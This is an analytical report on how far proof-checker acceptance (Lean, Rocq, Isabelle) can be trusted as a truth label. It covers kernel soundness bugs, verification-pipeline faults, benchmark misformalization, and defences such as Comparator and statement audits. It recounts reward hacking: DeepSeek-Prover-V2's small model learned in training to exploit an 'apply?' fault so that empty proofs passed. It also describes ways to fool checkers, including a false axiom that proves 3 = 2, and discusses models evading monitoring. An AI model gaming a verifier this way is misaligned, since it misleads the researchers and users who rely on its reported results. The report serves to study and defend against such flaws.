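| Conflicts with library axioms | 6 | Wrong definition in the floating-point library | Versions 8.11.0 to 8.15.1 |
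| Modules | 5 | Built-in operations accepted in place of anything | Versions 8.11.0 to 8.18.0 |
| Access to the fields of a record | 3 | Recursive records that escaped the termination check | September 2014 to March 2016 |
| Other | 3 | Stored files not properly checked | Versions 8.10 to 8.18.1 |

Like Lean, Rocq sorts its types into numbered levels, called universes, so that no type can contain itself. Users normally write just "Type", and the kernel collects constraints such as "level i is below level j" and checks that they are compatible. If the kernel loses a constraint, someone may be able to build a paradoxical type that the levels are meant to prevent. A feature added in May 2006, which lets a type such as "list" work at several levels, caused four of the listed bugs. Developers fixed the first in 2011 and the last in November 2019.

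**Guard conditions.** Rocq also has to ensure that every recursive function terminates. *Towards Formalising the Guard Checker of Rocq* (Tan and Forster, 2025) shows why with a function that takes a number n, is declared to return a proof of False, and calls itself on the same n. The function never returns, but if Rocq accepted its definition, applying it to 0 would count as a proof of False. The guard checker, a part of the kernel, therefore allows a recursive call only on a smaller piece of the input.

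When functions call one another, it is hard to tell which arguments count as smaller. VulnCheck's *guard checker accepts fixpoint passed as a higher order argument* describes a bug in which a recursive function is passed to a second recursive function, which applies it to a value that is not smaller. Rocq would have caught this if the second function had been an ordinary definition, because the checker examines the bodies of ordinary definitions.

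Another bug involved functions that call each other but never themselves. The checker checked only self-calls, so it wrongly treated certain inputs as never changing. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-72703*, an entry in a public database of software vulnerabilities, this made it possible to define a number equal to its own successor. The bug appeared in version 8.20 and remained until 9.2.0. VulnCheck, a security company, credits Stérin with discovering both bugs, so they may be among the seven from March.

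**Modules.** A module is a package of definitions with an interface that describes what it provides. The kernel must check that the module matches its interface and that combining modules loses no information. One known flaw lets a user prove False in a module with universe checking switched off, then export the result with no record that checking was off.

Rocq's command `Print Assumptions`, the counterpart of Lean's `#print axioms`, misses this. VulnCheck's *Coq and Rocq Prover Print Assumptions omits unsafe universe checking* explains that the command reports the resulting proof as depending on no assumptions. A separate program, coqchk, which rechecks compiled Rocq files, rejects the proof. `Print Assumptions` also reported nothing wrong for the functions that call each other, or for a bug in which universe checking no longer matched its own setting after a module closed. OSV's *CVE-2026-72714*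 listed no fix for that last bug in August 2026. Fedora, a Linux distribution, closed its report on the bug in October, when it packaged Rocq 9.3.0.

**Compiled evaluation.** Some proofs need long calculations, so Rocq has two fast evaluators in addition to its basic one. They compile expressions to bytecode or machine code before running them. Most of the 19 evaluation bugs were in these two. In one case, the compiler translated the name α to `__U03b1_`, which a user could also give to something else. The two names were then identical, and a user could exploit this to prove that True equals False.

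Sixteen of the 19 bugs did not affect coqchk, because it has no fast evaluators. Rechecking a file with coqchk therefore avoids a large share of Rocq's known bugs, although Sozeau notes that some calculations may be infeasible with the basic evaluator. Several other bugs on the list affected both programs.

The list also records that in 2014 Enrico Tassi ran the checker coqchk on Mathematical Components, a large library of formal algebra, and discovered that Rocq's compiled files left out some universe constraints. The developers noted that someone could have exploited this by mistake. The case looks like a counterexample to Paulson's remark that he knew of no independent checker catching an error that a kernel had missed, though he might reply that coqchk is not very independent, since it comes from the same project as the kernel.

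### Isabelle

Isabelle constructs recursive functions outside its kernel, so the kernel cannot have Rocq's guard-checking bugs. Isabelle's best-documented failures come from the software that organizes the checking.

Paulson described several such failures in a January 2026 post on broken proofs. Isabelle checks proofs in parallel to save time, so it can start on later theorems while an earlier proof is still running. In one failure, a proof got stuck and the checking continued past it. Later theorems could then appear to be proved although they relied on a result whose proof never finished.

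Users had discussed a related problem in 2016. Someone had exploited multithreading to construct a circular proof, which relied on the theorem it was supposed to prove.

A more ordinary mistake reached users in December 2025 with Isabelle2025-1. Isabelle has a command that checks whole projects without a user present, and by default it should reject "sorry", the placeholder for a missing proof. *Isabelle2025-2 supersedes Isabelle2025-1* (Makarius, 2026) explains that options were confused in the release, so the command treated these projects as interactive sessions and accepted the placeholder. The kernel's rules of inference were not at fault. A corrected release followed in January, but until then a script that relied on the command for its labels could have marked unproved theorems as proved.

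Isabelle normally discards the details of a proof once the kernel has produced the theorem. To check the theorem again, someone has to rerun the original script in Isabelle, which means trusting the same kernel and surrounding software. Lean and Rocq store the proof, so a user can check it with a different program.

Isabelle can optionally record proofs. In the 2016 discussion, Tobias Nipkow reported that the recorded version of the circular proof failed when rechecked, as it should. So a stored proof can expose an error in Isabelle too. But he added that the recorded proofs share a lot of infrastructure with the rest of the system. When Randy Pollack asked about a stand-alone checker, Makarius, a leading Isabelle developer, replied that he kept asking the same question. He wanted a checker that other people maintained and that ran on a different implementation of the programming language.

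As another safeguard, Paulson suggested writing proofs that a mathematician can read and verify without software. Mark Adams objected that this does little for proofs with highly automated steps, such as much of Flyspeck, the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture about packing spheres. Verifying proofs by hand would also be impractical for thousands of labels.

Paulson thinks Isabelle has had few soundness bugs, though more than its relatives HOL Light and HOL4. Makarius wrote in 2016 that no system in this family had ever been completely correct.

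### How often does an accepted proof depend on a bug?

The number of bugs in a kernel is a poor guide to the number of wrong labels. A bug can remain in a kernel for thirteen years without affecting any theorem if nobody writes the strange definition that triggers it. But one bug is enough to get every false claim accepted if the person or program writing the proofs knows about it.

For labels, the relevant rate is the share of accepted claims that are false. A proof that depends on a kernel bug may still have a true conclusion. If the bug lets through a proof with an unintentional gap, the theorem will often still be true, because mathematicians mostly try to prove true things.

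Rocq's developers estimate the risk from most of the bugs on their list. They consider many unlikely to arise by chance, and some require a specially written plugin or a hand-made file, but others could affect honest proofs. In versions 8.10.0 to 8.10.2, a multiplication error made every calculation with one large-number library wrong on 32-bit machines. From 8.11.0 to 8.15.1, anyone who used the floating-point library's axioms was working from contradictory assumptions.

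Still, the list does not mention any published theorem that turned out to be false because of a kernel bug. This is weak evidence, since the list records bugs and its maintainers had no particular reason to track the theorems they affected. But people usually rerun old proofs when they move to a new version of Rocq. A proof that depended on a bug fixed in that version would tend to fail, and a failure in the proof of a well-known theorem would probably have attracted attention.

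*The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (Monniaux and Boulmé, 2022) examines whether CompCert's developers could have exploited a Rocq bug by accident. CompCert is a C compiler with a Rocq proof that the machine code it generates behaves like the source program, so a false theorem there could mean wrong machine code. Monniaux and Boulmé went through Rocq's list of bugs and judged an accidental exploit highly unlikely. The mistake would have had to look innocent to anyone who read CompCert's source, and to produce wrong code so rarely that testing missed it.

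They also confirmed that CompCert never switches off the guard checker. CompCert does call the bytecode evaluator directly in a few places, and possibly elsewhere through tactics, so the evaluation bugs have some relevance. CompCert has had bugs that could produce wrong code, but such bugs can occur even when the proof is correct, for instance if CompCert's formal description of a processor is wrong.

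For Lean, there is something closer to a measurement. The verified kernel con-leche accepts all of Mathlib's nearly 300,000 theorems. If con-leche's own proof is right, none of those theorems was accepted only because of an error in the official kernel's rules. If the theorems were independent cases, zero failures in 300,000 would put the true rate of such false acceptances below about 1 in 100,000 with 95% confidence. But Mathlib's theorems build on one another and went through human review, so the exact bound may not hold for other proofs. Still, the rate appears to be very low for honest mathematics, and errors elsewhere, such as in the formal statements, probably matter much more.

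We can infer little from these numbers about a model that is rewarded whenever a kernel accepts its output. Stérin's experiment showed that a model could find the strange definitions such a model would need, though Stérin had told it to look and given it tips.

Suppose a model is given 1,000 claims to prove, 300 of which are false. If it only writes honest proofs, a kernel bug will almost certainly make no difference, and the checker will accept none of the 300. If it has found a bug that lets it prove False, and uses that proof whenever it gets stuck, the checker will accept all 300. The same kernel can therefore mislabel none of the false claims or all of them, depending on whether the model exploits the bug.

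Nobody has measured where real models fall between these extremes. Breitner reported that he had not seen agents exploit Lean bugs unprompted, but this is one expert's experience and may not cover training inside AI companies. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, the post that announced the $256 bet, argues that a model trained to get past both the Lean kernel and a company's monitoring systems could probably fool many people too. If so, the absence of known cases would be less reassuring, because successful exploits would go unnoticed.

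One could estimate the rate without catching a model cheating. This would involve giving the model many claims known to be false, mixed in with open ones, and counting how many of the false claims the kernel accepts. The false claims would have to look as difficult as the open ones, since a model that could easily refute them might not try to cheat.

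## Proofs that were accepted without being checked

At the end of April 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a pair of AI models that write Lean proofs. At least three of the proofs DeepSeek counted as successes had never reached Lean's kernel. A bug in the software around the kernel let them through, and the models had come across it during training without being asked to look for bugs.

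### A skill that turned out to be a bug

*DeepSeek-Prover-V2* (Ren, Shao and colleagues, 2025) describes two models, one with 671 billion parameters and one with 7 billion. In the last stage of training, a proof earned a reward of 1 if Lean verified it and 0 otherwise. The larger model then proved 88.9% of the test problems in miniF2F, a set drawn mainly from school mathematics competitions. It also proved 49 of the 658 problems in PutnamBench, which come from a hard competition for undergraduates.

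The small model did surprisingly well on PutnamBench when it wrote proofs directly, without reasoning in words first. It solved 13 problems that the large model had not. Many of its proofs used Lean's functions for cardinal numbers, which measure the sizes of sets. Ren and colleagues presented this as a skill the model had acquired through reinforcement learning and printed two examples in an appendix.

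On May 1, in the online discussion *DeepSeek-Prover V2* (Jiang, 2025), Wang Jingting, who had been trying out the small model, questioned both printed proofs, which used a tactic called "apply?" and seemed to prove nothing of substance. Jason Rute, another participant, noticed that one proof ignored most of the theorem's assumptions. Other Lean users went through DeepSeek's published miniF2F proofs and found a third case. At first they suspected the program that passes proofs to Lean, or a limit on how many messages the editor displays. The next day Thomas Zhu reduced the problem to a few lines and showed that it came from Lean itself.

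### How the placeholder escaped the warning

The tactic "apply?" searches the library for people who are still writing a proof and lists theorems that might help. If none of them finishes the proof, it fills the gap with a placeholder so that the user can continue. *LeanTree* (2025) notes that this placeholder means the same as "sorry", and Lean normally warns the user about it.

Zhu (2025), in *apply? might suppress other warnings/errors*, explains why the warning did not appear:

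1. The placeholder was of a special kind. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.16.0* (2025) defines a synthetic "sorry" as one that originates from the elaborator, which is supposed to report an error before it inserts one. "apply?" inserted one without reporting anything.
2. The proof contained a second, unrelated error. The functions for cardinal numbers had left a universe level undetermined, and Lean should have said so. But Lean hides error messages that involve a synthetic placeholder, on the assumption that the user has already seen the original error.
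3. The hidden error still stopped Lean from processing the theorem. Lean never sent the proof to the kernel and never added the theorem to its environment. The usual warning about "sorry" comes at that later stage, so it didn't appear either.

The resulting file produced no errors or warnings, but it contained no theorem. Huajian Xin, a co-author of the paper, said that the checking program for DeepSeek's previous prover relied on Lean's messages and that the new one probably did too. If so, the new program would have treated the absence of errors and warnings as success.

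Kim Morrison, a Lean developer, classified the fault as a user interface bug rather than a soundness bug, because no later proof could use a theorem that did not exist. Morrison argued that anyone who grades proofs automatically should confirm that the theorem is in the environment. Rute agreed that DeepSeek should have done more, but pointed out that several standard checks would also have missed the problem. I think Morrison's remedy is the right one for labels, because it confirms that the theorem exists and doesn't depend on every part of Lean reporting its own failures.

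DeepSeek was using Lean 4.9.0, which was about ten months old. Lean 4.13.0 had removed this version of the fault by moving the check on universe levels to a later stage. Zhu then found a related case that still affected current versions, and the developers fixed it in May 2025 for Lean 4.20.0.

### What happened to the scores

The large model's main results hardly changed. A participant in Jiang's discussion ran `#print axioms` on the published miniF2F proofs, and 438 of the 439 passed. The faulty proof was in the validation half of the benchmark, so the 88.9% score on the test half did not change. In June George Tsoukalas, who runs the PutnamBench leaderboard, checked all 49 PutnamBench proofs that DeepSeek had submitted, and they passed. The PutnamBench score dropped to 47 only because two of the formal statements were much easier than the problems they were meant to express.

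The bug casts doubt on the small model's 13 extra problems. DeepSeek revised its paper in July, and according to another participant the paper now acknowledges that the small model used the bug to pass several PutnamBench problems. The revision adds that the large model's output showed no such behaviour. That may be slightly too generous, because the faulty miniF2F proof disappeared from the published files at the time of the revision, and the large model's score in one category of validation problems fell from 18 out of 18 to 17.

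The original scores suggest that most of the 13 were empty. On the other benchmarks in the paper, the small model did better when it reasoned before writing a proof. On PutnamBench, with 1,024 attempts per problem, its original score was 11 problems with reasoning and 23 without. Subtracting the 13 leaves 10 without reasoning, which fits the pattern on the other benchmarks.

If that is right, more than half of the small model's accepted proofs in this mode were worthless, compared with one in 439 on miniF2F. An error rate measured on easy claims can therefore be far below the rate on hard ones. The two Putnam theorems in the appendix are true, so anyone who labelled them "true" because their proofs were accepted would have been right by luck. The same fault would also have let false statements through.

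The incident shows that a model can learn to exploit a fault in Lean without anyone suggesting it. The model only has to find the fault by chance once in a huge number of attempts, after which the reward makes similar proofs more common. Ammanamanchi and colleagues conclude that provers trained by reinforcement learning will find and exploit any loophole that increases their reward. One incident cannot support a claim that strong, and the models used the trick less often than Rute expected, given that it could have "solved" almost anything. Perhaps this was because the trick also needed the second error.

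The problem also affected later research. *Prover Agent* (2025) took its DeepSeek figures from the corrected paper and reran the experiments for a competing prover because the original checks might have accepted invalid proofs.

### Placeholders that Lean reports

An ordinary `sorry`, Lean's placeholder for a missing proof, is easier to detect. Anyone who counts a theorem containing one as proved is trusting the author that a proof exists. In *What “Lean-Verified” Means, and What It Does Not*, Sonny used `sorry` to "prove" 2 + 2 = 5 in Lean 4.34.1. The build succeeded with a warning, and `#print axioms` listed `sorryAx`, the axiom that `sorry` relies on.

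Benchmark authors often put `sorry` where the proof of an unsolved problem should go. Ammanamanchi and colleagues warn that Lean then adds the statement to the environment as if someone had proved it, so a model could "solve" the problem by citing it. They recommend the keyword `proof_wanted`, which checks that a statement is well formed but does not make it available to later proofs. `#print axioms` would also expose such a solution by listing `sorryAx`.

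While investigating the DeepSeek proofs, Zhu found that the `#print axioms` command in Lean 4.19.0 could report that a theorem depended on no axioms even when its proof contained "sorry". That version processed parts of a file in parallel, and the theorem had been added to one record of the environment but not to the kernel's record, which the command read. Lean did print an error, so the build failed. In the DeepSeek case the build had succeeded and `#print axioms` had failed, so Zhu suggested using both checks, but doubted that they would be enough to catch the next bug.

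### An axiom that looks harmless

With a declared axiom, the reader trusts that the axiom is true. A false one may look perfectly reasonable:

```lean
axiom sub_then_add (a b : Nat) : (a - b) + b = a

theorem three_eq_two : (3 : Nat) = 2 :=
  sub_then_add 2 3
```

Under the axiom, subtracting a number and then adding it back changes nothing, so (a − b) + b = a. But Lean's subtraction on natural numbers stops at zero, so (2 − 3) + 3 equals 3. With a = 2 and b = 3, the axiom therefore implies that 3 = 2, and the theorem only cites the axiom. Because 3 = 2 contradicts the rest of arithmetic, every other statement becomes provable too.

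The kernel correctly verifies that the theorem follows from the axiom. `#print axioms three_eq_two` lists `sub_then_add`, which shows that the proof depends on something beyond Lean's three standard axioms. The command prints only the axiom's name and cannot show whether the axiom is true. Someone has to read the axiom, or a script has to reject every theorem that depends on an unapproved one. The problem files of some benchmarks also contain added axioms, which a model can use without having written them.

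The table shows the results of three common checks on four kinds of bad proof. The first row comes from Rute's (2025) summary of the DeepSeek affair in *DeepSeek-Prover V2 TODO List*, and the others come from Sonny's tests. Replaying means running the stored theorems through Lean's kernel again.

| Problem | Build | `#print axioms` | Replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| "apply?" fault in Lean 4.9.0 | Succeeds without a warning | Cannot find the theorem | Succeeds, as there is nothing to replay |
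| "sorry" | Succeeds with a warning | Lists `sorryAx` | Succeeds |
| Added axiom | Succeeds | Lists the axiom | Succeeds |
| Kernel check switched off by a debugging option | Succeeds | Lists nothing | Fails |

Replaying catches only the last problem, because a proof that uses a false axiom still follows the kernel's rules. The independent kernel nanoda rejected all three of Sonny's bad files, but it rejected the two in the middle only because Sonny had set it to allow no axioms except the three standard ones.

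### Trusting the compiler

Lean can settle some claims by calculation. For example, it could prove that 1,000,003 is prime by trying every possible divisor. The tactic `decide` has Lean's kernel do this calculation, which can be very slow. `native_decide` instead compiles the calculation to machine code, runs it and accepts the answer through an axiom.

The proof then depends on the compiler, the runtime and any fast replacements that programmers have supplied for Lean's functions. Lean does not require programmers to prove that a replacement gives the same results as the original definition. Ammanamanchi and colleagues report that faulty replacements and compiler bugs have both led to proofs of False.

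`#print axioms` shows that a theorem used `native_decide`, but not which compiled functions the calculation called or whether any of them is faulty. Ammanamanchi and colleagues call the axiom that `native_decide` adds `Lean.ofReduceBool`, while a more recent example has a separate axiom named after the theorem. A script that searches for the old name would miss the new one. It is safer to list the allowed axioms and reject all others.

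A more recent example is the few-line "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that Ilunga and colleagues at the security company Trail of Bits published in September 2026. It relied on a mismatch between Lean's logical definition of the function that extracts part of a string and the compiled version of that function. If the requested position is far beyond the end of the string, the logical definition returns an empty string, but the compiled version returned the whole original string.

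Lean could therefore prove by ordinary evaluation that the extracted text was empty, and by native evaluation that it was not. This contradiction implies Fermat's theorem and also its negation. Ilunga confirms that the proof used `native_decide`, since `#print axioms` lists the three standard axioms and a fourth for native evaluation. The kernel worked correctly, but it had accepted an axiom about the result of a program, and that result was wrong.

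Lean's developers merged a fix for the underlying memory problem about three hours after the report. Five days after the report, they removed the remaining difference between the definition and the compiled code. The repairs are in the first release candidate of Lean 4.34.0.

Every kernel also depends on a compiler and a runtime, as the reference-count bug showed. But a kernel is one fixed program, which people can test heavily or even verify. `native_decide` lets whoever writes a proof choose the program and its input. A fault in any compiled function, even one that handles text, can then allow a proof of a false statement about numbers.

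It is hard to say how often such proofs occur in practice. *ProofGate*, an audit of 635 published proofs by DeepSeek-Prover-V2 and another prover, Kimina, found no "sorry" and no extra axioms apart from those that express trust in the compiler. The audit covered 438 proofs by DeepSeek's model, one fewer than the original release, so the faulty proof had probably already been removed. Published successes are also weak evidence of what a model submits during training.

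### What Comparator adds

Comparator guards against several of these problems. It compares the submitted theorem with a trusted copy that the submitter cannot change, permits only a conservative set of axioms, and disallows `native_decide`.

A participant in Jiang's discussion wrote a file that changed the meaning of Lean's square root notation, so that the "square root" of 2 was 2 itself. The theorem still looked like a statement about square roots. SafeVerify, an older tool, compared the translated statements rather than the text and rejected the theorem because it used a different function. `#print axioms` could not have revealed the change, because the proof needed no axioms.

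The restriction on axioms blocks "sorry", the false axiom about subtraction and the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Ammanamanchi and colleagues say that Comparator does not address the "apply?" fault. This puzzles me, because a tool that compares a submitted theorem with a trusted copy must first find the submitted theorem. SafeVerify rejected DeepSeek's faulty miniF2F proof because it could not find the theorem. When Morrison tried a small example of the same fault on Rob Lewis's automatic grader for students' homework, the grader rejected it for the same reason.

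Strict checking also produces failures that have nothing to do with truth. SafeVerify rejected a proof of 2 + 2 = 4 because it used `native_decide`. One of DeepSeek's valid miniF2F proofs needed almost 18 gigabytes of memory, so it failed on some people's laptops and passed on a larger machine. Updating Lean to avoid the "apply?" fault caused more failures. When a participant reran DeepSeek's miniF2F proofs in Lean 4.19.0, 73 failed, mostly because the mathematical library had renamed theorems since version 4.9.0. Recording these failures as "false" would have introduced many more errors than the single false accept the update was meant to remove.

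Comparator can still fail through bugs in its own code or in the kernels, or because the trusted copy misstates the problem. Tsoukalas found the two faulty PutnamBench statements only by reading the formal proofs alongside the informal ones, after SafeVerify had passed all 49.

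## Benchmark theorems that state the wrong thing

The two faulty PutnamBench statements that Tsoukalas found by hand are examples of misformalization, where a formal statement differs in meaning from the informal one. The best evidence on how often this happens comes from benchmarks, the problem sets developers use to test AI provers. Each problem pairs an English statement with a Lean one, so people can compare the two.

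### An audit of five benchmarks

In June 2026 Ammanamanchi and colleagues published an audit of five Lean benchmarks: miniF2F (488 problems), ProofNet (371 undergraduate exercises), FormalMath (5,560 problems from school to university level), CombiBench (100 problems in combinatorics) and ProverBench (325 problems, released by DeepSeek). Other people had copied, corrected and re-released several of them, so the audit covered 13 variants. Automatic checkers produced 4,833 findings, 398 of which come with a certificate that a machine can check, such as a set of values for which the theorem fails.

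Most of the findings are warnings of possible errors, so these counts are not error rates. When a theorem subtracts one natural number from another, for instance, the checker tries to prove from the theorem's assumptions that the result cannot go below zero, and it reports the subtraction if it fails. It succeeds in only about 60% of the cases where such a condition holds, so many harmless expressions trigger a warning. The total also counts 74 findings twice, because two versions of miniF2F contain the same statements split into different subsets. On the other hand, the checkers miss any mistake that can't be detected mechanically, such as leaving out part of the question.

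Of the 398 certified findings, 199 are axioms in ProverBench. For these, the certificate shows only that someone declared an axiom, not that the axiom is false. The audit's appendix gives the example that −a/(1 + a) > −1 whenever a > −1, which is true. Of the other 199 findings, 141 are in the full version of FormalMath, so at most 2.5% of its problems have a certified defect.

### Which way each defect errs

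The effect on a label depends on whether the formal statement asserts less or more than the informal claim. If it asserts less, Lean may accept a proof of it even though the claim is false, which is a false accept. If it asserts more, it may be false even though the claim is true. Nobody can then prove the formal statement, so the claim gets no label, or a false reject if someone proves the statement's negation.

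One miniF2F problem asks for the maximum value of an expression, which is 112. In Lean, the theorem is only that the expression is at most 112, not that it ever reaches 112. The label "true" happens to be right here. But if someone who also needs false claims made one by changing 112 to 150, Lean would accept a proof that the expression is at most 150, and the false claim that the maximum is 150 would be labeled "true".

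This kind of error is hard to notice in benchmarks because nearly all their problems are true. The labelled claims used to choose among features must include false ones, since otherwise a feature that classified every claim as true would match every label.

A missing hypothesis usually makes a theorem stronger and harder to prove, because a theorem with fewer assumptions covers more cases. Ammanamanchi and colleagues describe the effect as the opposite. A CombiBench problem takes 997 points in a plane, marks the midpoint of every pair, and asks for a proof that there are at least 1,991 different midpoints. The first Lean version did not say that the points were distinct. If all 997 are in the same place, there is only one midpoint, so the formal statement is false and the likely error is a false reject.

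Leaving out a condition on something the prover has to find makes the theorem easier. One exercise is to find a prime number p for which every group of 312 elements has a certain kind of subgroup. The Lean version omits the requirement that p be prime, and p = 1 trivially satisfies everything else. A proof of this version doesn't establish the original claim, so the risk is a false accept.

Leaving out an assumption does not always make the label wrong. The audit's main example is a linear algebra theorem whose Lean version omits the assumption that a space is finite-dimensional. The theorem is true with or without that assumption.

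**Contradictory hypotheses.** Another CombiBench problem concerns an infinite word that repeats every N letters, where N is the smallest such number. The Lean version assumed that no number below N is a period of the word. But 0 is below N, and shifting a word by 0 places always leaves it unchanged, so no word satisfies the hypothesis. The audit includes a model's short proof that exploits this contradiction. As with the Collatz disproof, Lean's acceptance of the proof is not evidence about whether the original claim is true.

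**The wrong number type.** The smallest whole number n for which 1/2 is less than n/9 is 5. One Lean version of this problem computes both fractions with whole-number division, which discards the remainder. Then 1/2 equals 0, and n/9 equals 0 until n reaches 9. The answer to the Lean version is therefore 9, and Lean would accept a proof that 5 is wrong, which is a false reject of the correct answer.

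**Subtraction that stops at zero.** A textbook problem gives a quantity on day t as t² − 12t + 180, for days 1 to 6, and asks when it equals 160. The answer is day 2. In Lean, subtracting a larger natural number from a smaller one gives 0, so t² − 12t is 0 on all six days. The quantity is then always 180, and the correct answer becomes false. This is another false reject, though the same convention caused a false accept in the `diff_nonneg` example.

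**Division by zero that returns zero.** One exercise asks for a proof of this inequality:

(a₁b₁ + … + aₙbₙ)² ≤ (1·a₁² + … + n·aₙ²) × (b₁²/1 + … + bₙ²/n)

The Lean statement numbers the terms from 0 instead of 1. With one term, it becomes (ab)² ≤ (0·a²) × (b²/0). Lean sets b²/0 to 0, so the right-hand side is 0 and the statement fails for a = b = 1. The convention can also make a false statement provable. "Some number x satisfies 1/x = 0" is false in ordinary arithmetic, but Lean accepts a proof that uses x = 0.

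### What repairs do to the scores

Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh (2025), in *miniF2F-Lean Revisited*, compared all 488 miniF2F problems with their Lean versions by hand. They corrected more than 300 Lean statements and found errors in about 40%. They released the corrected benchmark, miniF2F-v2, in two versions. In the simpler version, the English and Lean statements match but may give away the answer. The competition version restores the original contest problems, so a prover may have to find the answer as well as prove it.

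Their results suggest that weakened statements are much more common than false ones. They classed 88 problems as simplified, 81 as excessively simplified and 16 as unprovable. The simplified group includes some harmless cases, such as a problem whose Lean version explicitly states that certain denominators are not zero. If we count only the excessively simplified and unprovable problems, about 20% were defective. That is close to the 16.4% that *ReForm* (2025) reports for miniF2F, so the two estimates probably differ mainly in strictness.

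ProofNet seems to be worse. In *Improving Autoformalization using Type Checking*, Poiroux, Weiss and colleagues (2024) found mistakes in 118 of ProofNet's 371 entries (31.8%) and released a corrected version called ProofNet#. ReForm's figure for ProofNet is 38.5%.

The table shows how the repairs in the simpler version of miniF2F-v2 affected DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, the small model from the "apply?" incident.

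| Problems in the test half | Solved before repair | Solved after repair |
|---|---|---|
| All 244 | 73.4% | 68.1% |
| 40 simplified | 36 | 29 |
| 45 excessively simplified | 37 | 27 |
| 13 unprovable | 0 | 5 |

The model's score fell further, to 64.4%, on the competition version. Ospanov and colleagues ran the test in Lean 4.9.0, which still had the "apply?" fault, so a few of the proofs counted as successes may not prove their theorems.

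They also tested complete systems, which had to translate each English problem into Lean before proving it and got no credit for proving an oversimplified version. Here the repairs raised the scores. The best pair of models' score on the test half rose from 49.2% to 69.7%, partly because the corrected English statements were clearer and partly because they matched what the systems had to prove.

Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran a smaller test on 20 problems with certified defects. DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B and Kimina-Prover-8B solved none of the original statements, which were unprovable. After the researchers corrected the statements by hand, DeepSeek-Prover solved three and Kimina-Prover solved two. When they compared ProofNet with ProofNet#, however, they found that repairing weakened statements lowered the scores of the provers they tested, though they do not say by how much.

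False accepts and false rejects can partly cancel out in an overall benchmark score, but each one still leaves a wrong label in the data, which may favour the wrong feature.

A repaired benchmark can still contain errors. The audit's checkers produced eight certified findings in each version of miniF2F-v2, including three counterexamples. This seems to conflict with Ospanov and colleagues' statement that they supply a formal proof for every problem, because a theorem with a valid proof has no counterexample. The released files may differ from the ones they proved, or one of the two checks may be wrong. ProofNet# had one certified finding, down from five in the original.

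### Finding the errors

An AI prover can expose some bad statements by disproving them. *Maestro* (2026) describes a prover that disproved 22 statements from several benchmarks. One statement, from a Putnam problem about a function f, used "f 1/2" for the value of f at one half, which Lean parses as f(1) divided by 2. Most of the 22 were false because of translation errors, but in one case the source paper was wrong.

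This method finds only false statements. A prover can also find contradictory hypotheses by trying to derive a contradiction from them. But a weakened statement is usually true and provable, so someone has to compare the Lean version with the English one to find it.

People often miss these errors even when they look carefully. Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues spent ten months writing Lean versions of 50 theorems for *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026), and they reviewed each one. They then asked Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol to look for mistakes. The models found errors in 11 of the statements, which the researchers confirmed and fixed before releasing the dataset.

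*Fyan* (Zhao, Zou and colleagues, 2026) rechecked 300 pairs of English and Lean statements, half of which experts had labelled "consistent" and half "inconsistent". The recheck changed 56 of the 150 "consistent" labels and none of the "inconsistent" ones. Some of these changes may reflect a stricter standard, but so many in one direction suggest that the experts mostly erred by overlooking differences.

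A similar review in *SemantEq* (2026) changed 102 human labels from "equivalent" to "not equivalent". It examined only pairs labelled "equivalent", so it could not have found pairs wrongly labelled "not equivalent".

Zhao and colleagues also asked a language model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, whether each pair matched. Going by their figures, the model caught 123 of the 150 errors the experts had found, but only 8 of the 56 they had missed. The model and the experts seem to have overlooked many of the same errors. This is a problem for anyone who wants labels that can separate truth from human opinion, because the errors that survive review may be the ones that look right to people.

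A more structured procedure did better. The model first split the English statement into its assumptions and conclusions, then compared each part with the Lean version, and an ordinary program worked out the verdict. The procedure caught 29 of the 56 overlooked errors and raised about 10 false alarms among all 300 pairs.

Ammanamanchi and colleagues tested language models as auditors on 92 problems, asking separately about six kinds of error. GPT-5.2 found 91% of the known errors, but about three quarters of its alarms were false (recall 0.91, precision 0.24). Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a recall of 0.87 and a precision of 0.30. Some of the alarms counted as false may have been real errors that the model put in the wrong category, since each question concerned only one kind. The researchers chose problems with known errors, so the results don't measure how common errors are.

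Newer models seem to be better at auditing statements. *LeanReviewBench* (Qiu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested several on 197 statements from 18 Lean projects, and 110 of the statements did not match their sources. GPT-6.1 Sol classified 82.7% correctly, compared with 55.8% for calling every statement faulty. But another OpenAI model, GPT-6 Astra, proposed the reference labels, and a person decided the cases where its answer was uncertain. The score may therefore partly measure how often two related models agree.

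Someone who needs only a small set of labels can throw out every statement that a model flags and still have plenty left, so false alarms do little harm. Missed errors are more serious because each one leaves a potentially wrong label in the set.

### How often is automatic translation faithful?

Writing thousands of Lean statements by hand would take too long, so a large set of labels would probably depend on AI models to translate the claims. Estimates of how well they do this depend heavily on who checks the translations. Ospanov and colleagues found that an automatic judge approved about 97% of the miniF2F translations by a system called Herald, while human experts approved 66%. Herald had 128 attempts at each problem, which probably inflated the judge's figure by giving wrong translations more chances to get past it. When Herald had only one attempt, the judge was stricter than the experts.

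*Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026) gives the most informative recent estimate, based on 227 statements from university textbooks. It counts a translation as faithful if Lean could process it and two language models both gave it at least 9 out of 10, then compares these verdicts with human reviews.

An agent based on GPT-5.2, which could search Lean's library and read its error messages, translated 87.2% of the textbook statements into a form that Lean could process. The two judges accepted the translations of 57.7% of the textbook statements. Human reviewers confirmed that 54 of the 67 rejected translations were wrong, so at least 27% of the translations that Lean could process did not mean what the textbook said.

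A model can remove a Lean error message by changing what the theorem says. Access to error messages raised the share of statements that Lean could process by 49 percentage points, but the judges rejected nearly half of the additional statements.

One of the agent's mistakes shows how easily a reader can miss such errors. In the textbook's theorem, a nonempty set of invertible matrices contains the identity matrix if it is closed under multiplication and inverses. The Lean version omits the condition that the matrices are invertible. Lean's library defines the inverse of a non-invertible matrix as the zero matrix, so the set containing only the zero matrix satisfies every assumption but does not contain the identity. One of the three human reviewers gave this translation 10 out of 10, while the others gave it 5 and 2.

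More recent models do much better. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each had one attempt per statement and no tools, and Lean could process about 95% of their translations. GPT-5.2, the only judge, accepted translations of 83% of the statements for each model. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol then reviewed the 54 rejected translations and judged only 4 to be wrong. Most of the others were correct translations that GPT-5.2 had misjudged, or came from textbook statements that were faulty or ambiguous.

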